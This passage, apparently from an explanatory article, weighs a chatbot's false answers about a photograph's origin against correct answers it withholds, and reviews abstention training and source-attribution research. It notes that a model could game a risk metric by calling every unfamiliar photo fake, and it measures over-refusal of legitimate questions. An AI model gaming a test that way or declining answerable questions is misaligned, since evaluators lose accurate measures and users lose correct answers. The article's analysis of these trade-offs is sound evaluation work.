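Suppose people ask a chatbot about 1,000 photographs, and it lacks adequate evidence for 200 of them. Before training, it answers falsely for 60% of those 200 and, for simplicity, correctly for all of the other 800. Training lowers the 60% to 10% but makes the chatbot withhold its answers for 15% of the 800.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | 120 | 20 |
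| Correct answers | 800 | 680 |
| Correct answers withheld | 0 | 120 |
| Coverage | 92% | 70% |
| Risk | 13% | 3% |

Training prevents 100 false answers but also 120 correct ones, so it is worthwhile if a false answer does more than 1.2 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. This threshold depends heavily on how often evidence is missing. If the chatbot lacked evidence for only 20 of the 1,000 photographs, training would prevent ten false answers and 147 correct ones, so a false answer would have to do almost 15 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

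Training a model to decline usually helps newsrooms. A false source can lead to a false accusation, as happened to the lawmaker who posted the Dawwas photograph, and a journalist whose chatbot declines can still run a reverse image search. Someone curious about an old postcard may prefer a guess, as long as the chatbot labels it as one. It is harder to judge whether Grok should decline in its public replies on X, because the same reply reaches both curious people and people looking for evidence against someone.

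Developers can also adjust the balance between false abstentions and mirages after training. In the TIDE paper, making one model less likely to begin its answer with a refusal cut false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0%, but the mirage rate rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. Telling the original model to abstain when necessary produced a mirage rate of 7.0%, but the model declined 38.0% of the questions with the right picture. A separate program that compared the picture with the question and blocked poor matches prevented mirages in this model about as well as TIDE. It left fewer correct answers, though, because it could only discard the original model's answers.

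A chatbot can answer some parts of a question about an image's provenance and decline others. For example, it could give a location that a street sign supports but decline to name the photographer. A fair test would therefore score each part separately.

A test should count "This is probably fake" as an answer, not an abstention, because it makes a claim about the picture's origin. GPT-5 made a false claim of this kind when it called a real photograph from Gaza AI-generated. If such replies counted as abstentions, a model could lower its measured risk by calling every unfamiliar photograph fake. Copilot did abstain when it said it couldn't tell whether the altered picture of Elon Musk was real, though that statement may have been false, since two other chatbots recognised the fake.

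The wording of a refusal can cause a similar problem. TIDE trains models to reject a wrong picture by saying that it "does not show what the question is asking about". If a model gives that reply to the right picture, it makes a false statement as well as withholding an answer. "I can't tell from this picture who took it" would be safer, because it doesn't suggest that anything is wrong with the picture.

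### Storing the source with the fact

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) taught a model to recall which document each fact came from, rather than to decline. They trained a small text-only model with 1.1 billion parameters on 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document had an identifier made from parts of the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".

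In the most successful version, the researchers inserted the identifier after every sentence and trained the model on the resulting text. They then fine-tuned it to give both the answer and the identifier for questions about half of the documents, and tested it on the other half. The model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly. It ranked the right document first for 47.3% of those correct answers, so it got both the fact and the source right for about 42% of all questions. With random numbers as identifiers, the share of correct answers with the right document ranked first fell from 47.3% to 39.8%.

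The position of the identifier made a large difference. When it appeared only once, at the end of a document, the model seldom connected it with individual facts unless the model was also trained to write out the rest of the document before citing the identifier. Repeating the identifier after every sentence increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. The model also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders.

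Remembered photographs would be harder because each fact in this experiment appeared in only one document, whereas a famous news photograph appears on many pages. The test also allowed the model to produce only identifiers from its training data. A chatbot with the same restriction would have to choose an old source for a photograph taken after its training. It might then cite Hicks's portrait for the Dawwas photograph, and the precise reference would make the mistake more convincing. A version for images would need a response for when no stored source matches, and training examples in which a look-alike gets that response.

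*Remembering Through Change* (2026) describes a related system for images that keeps its records outside the model's weights. In this system, an AI agent labels each item it stores from a conversation as seen in an image, mentioned in text, or both. Labels like these could stop an agent from treating a user's claim as something visible in a picture, but they wouldn't help it tell one photograph from another.
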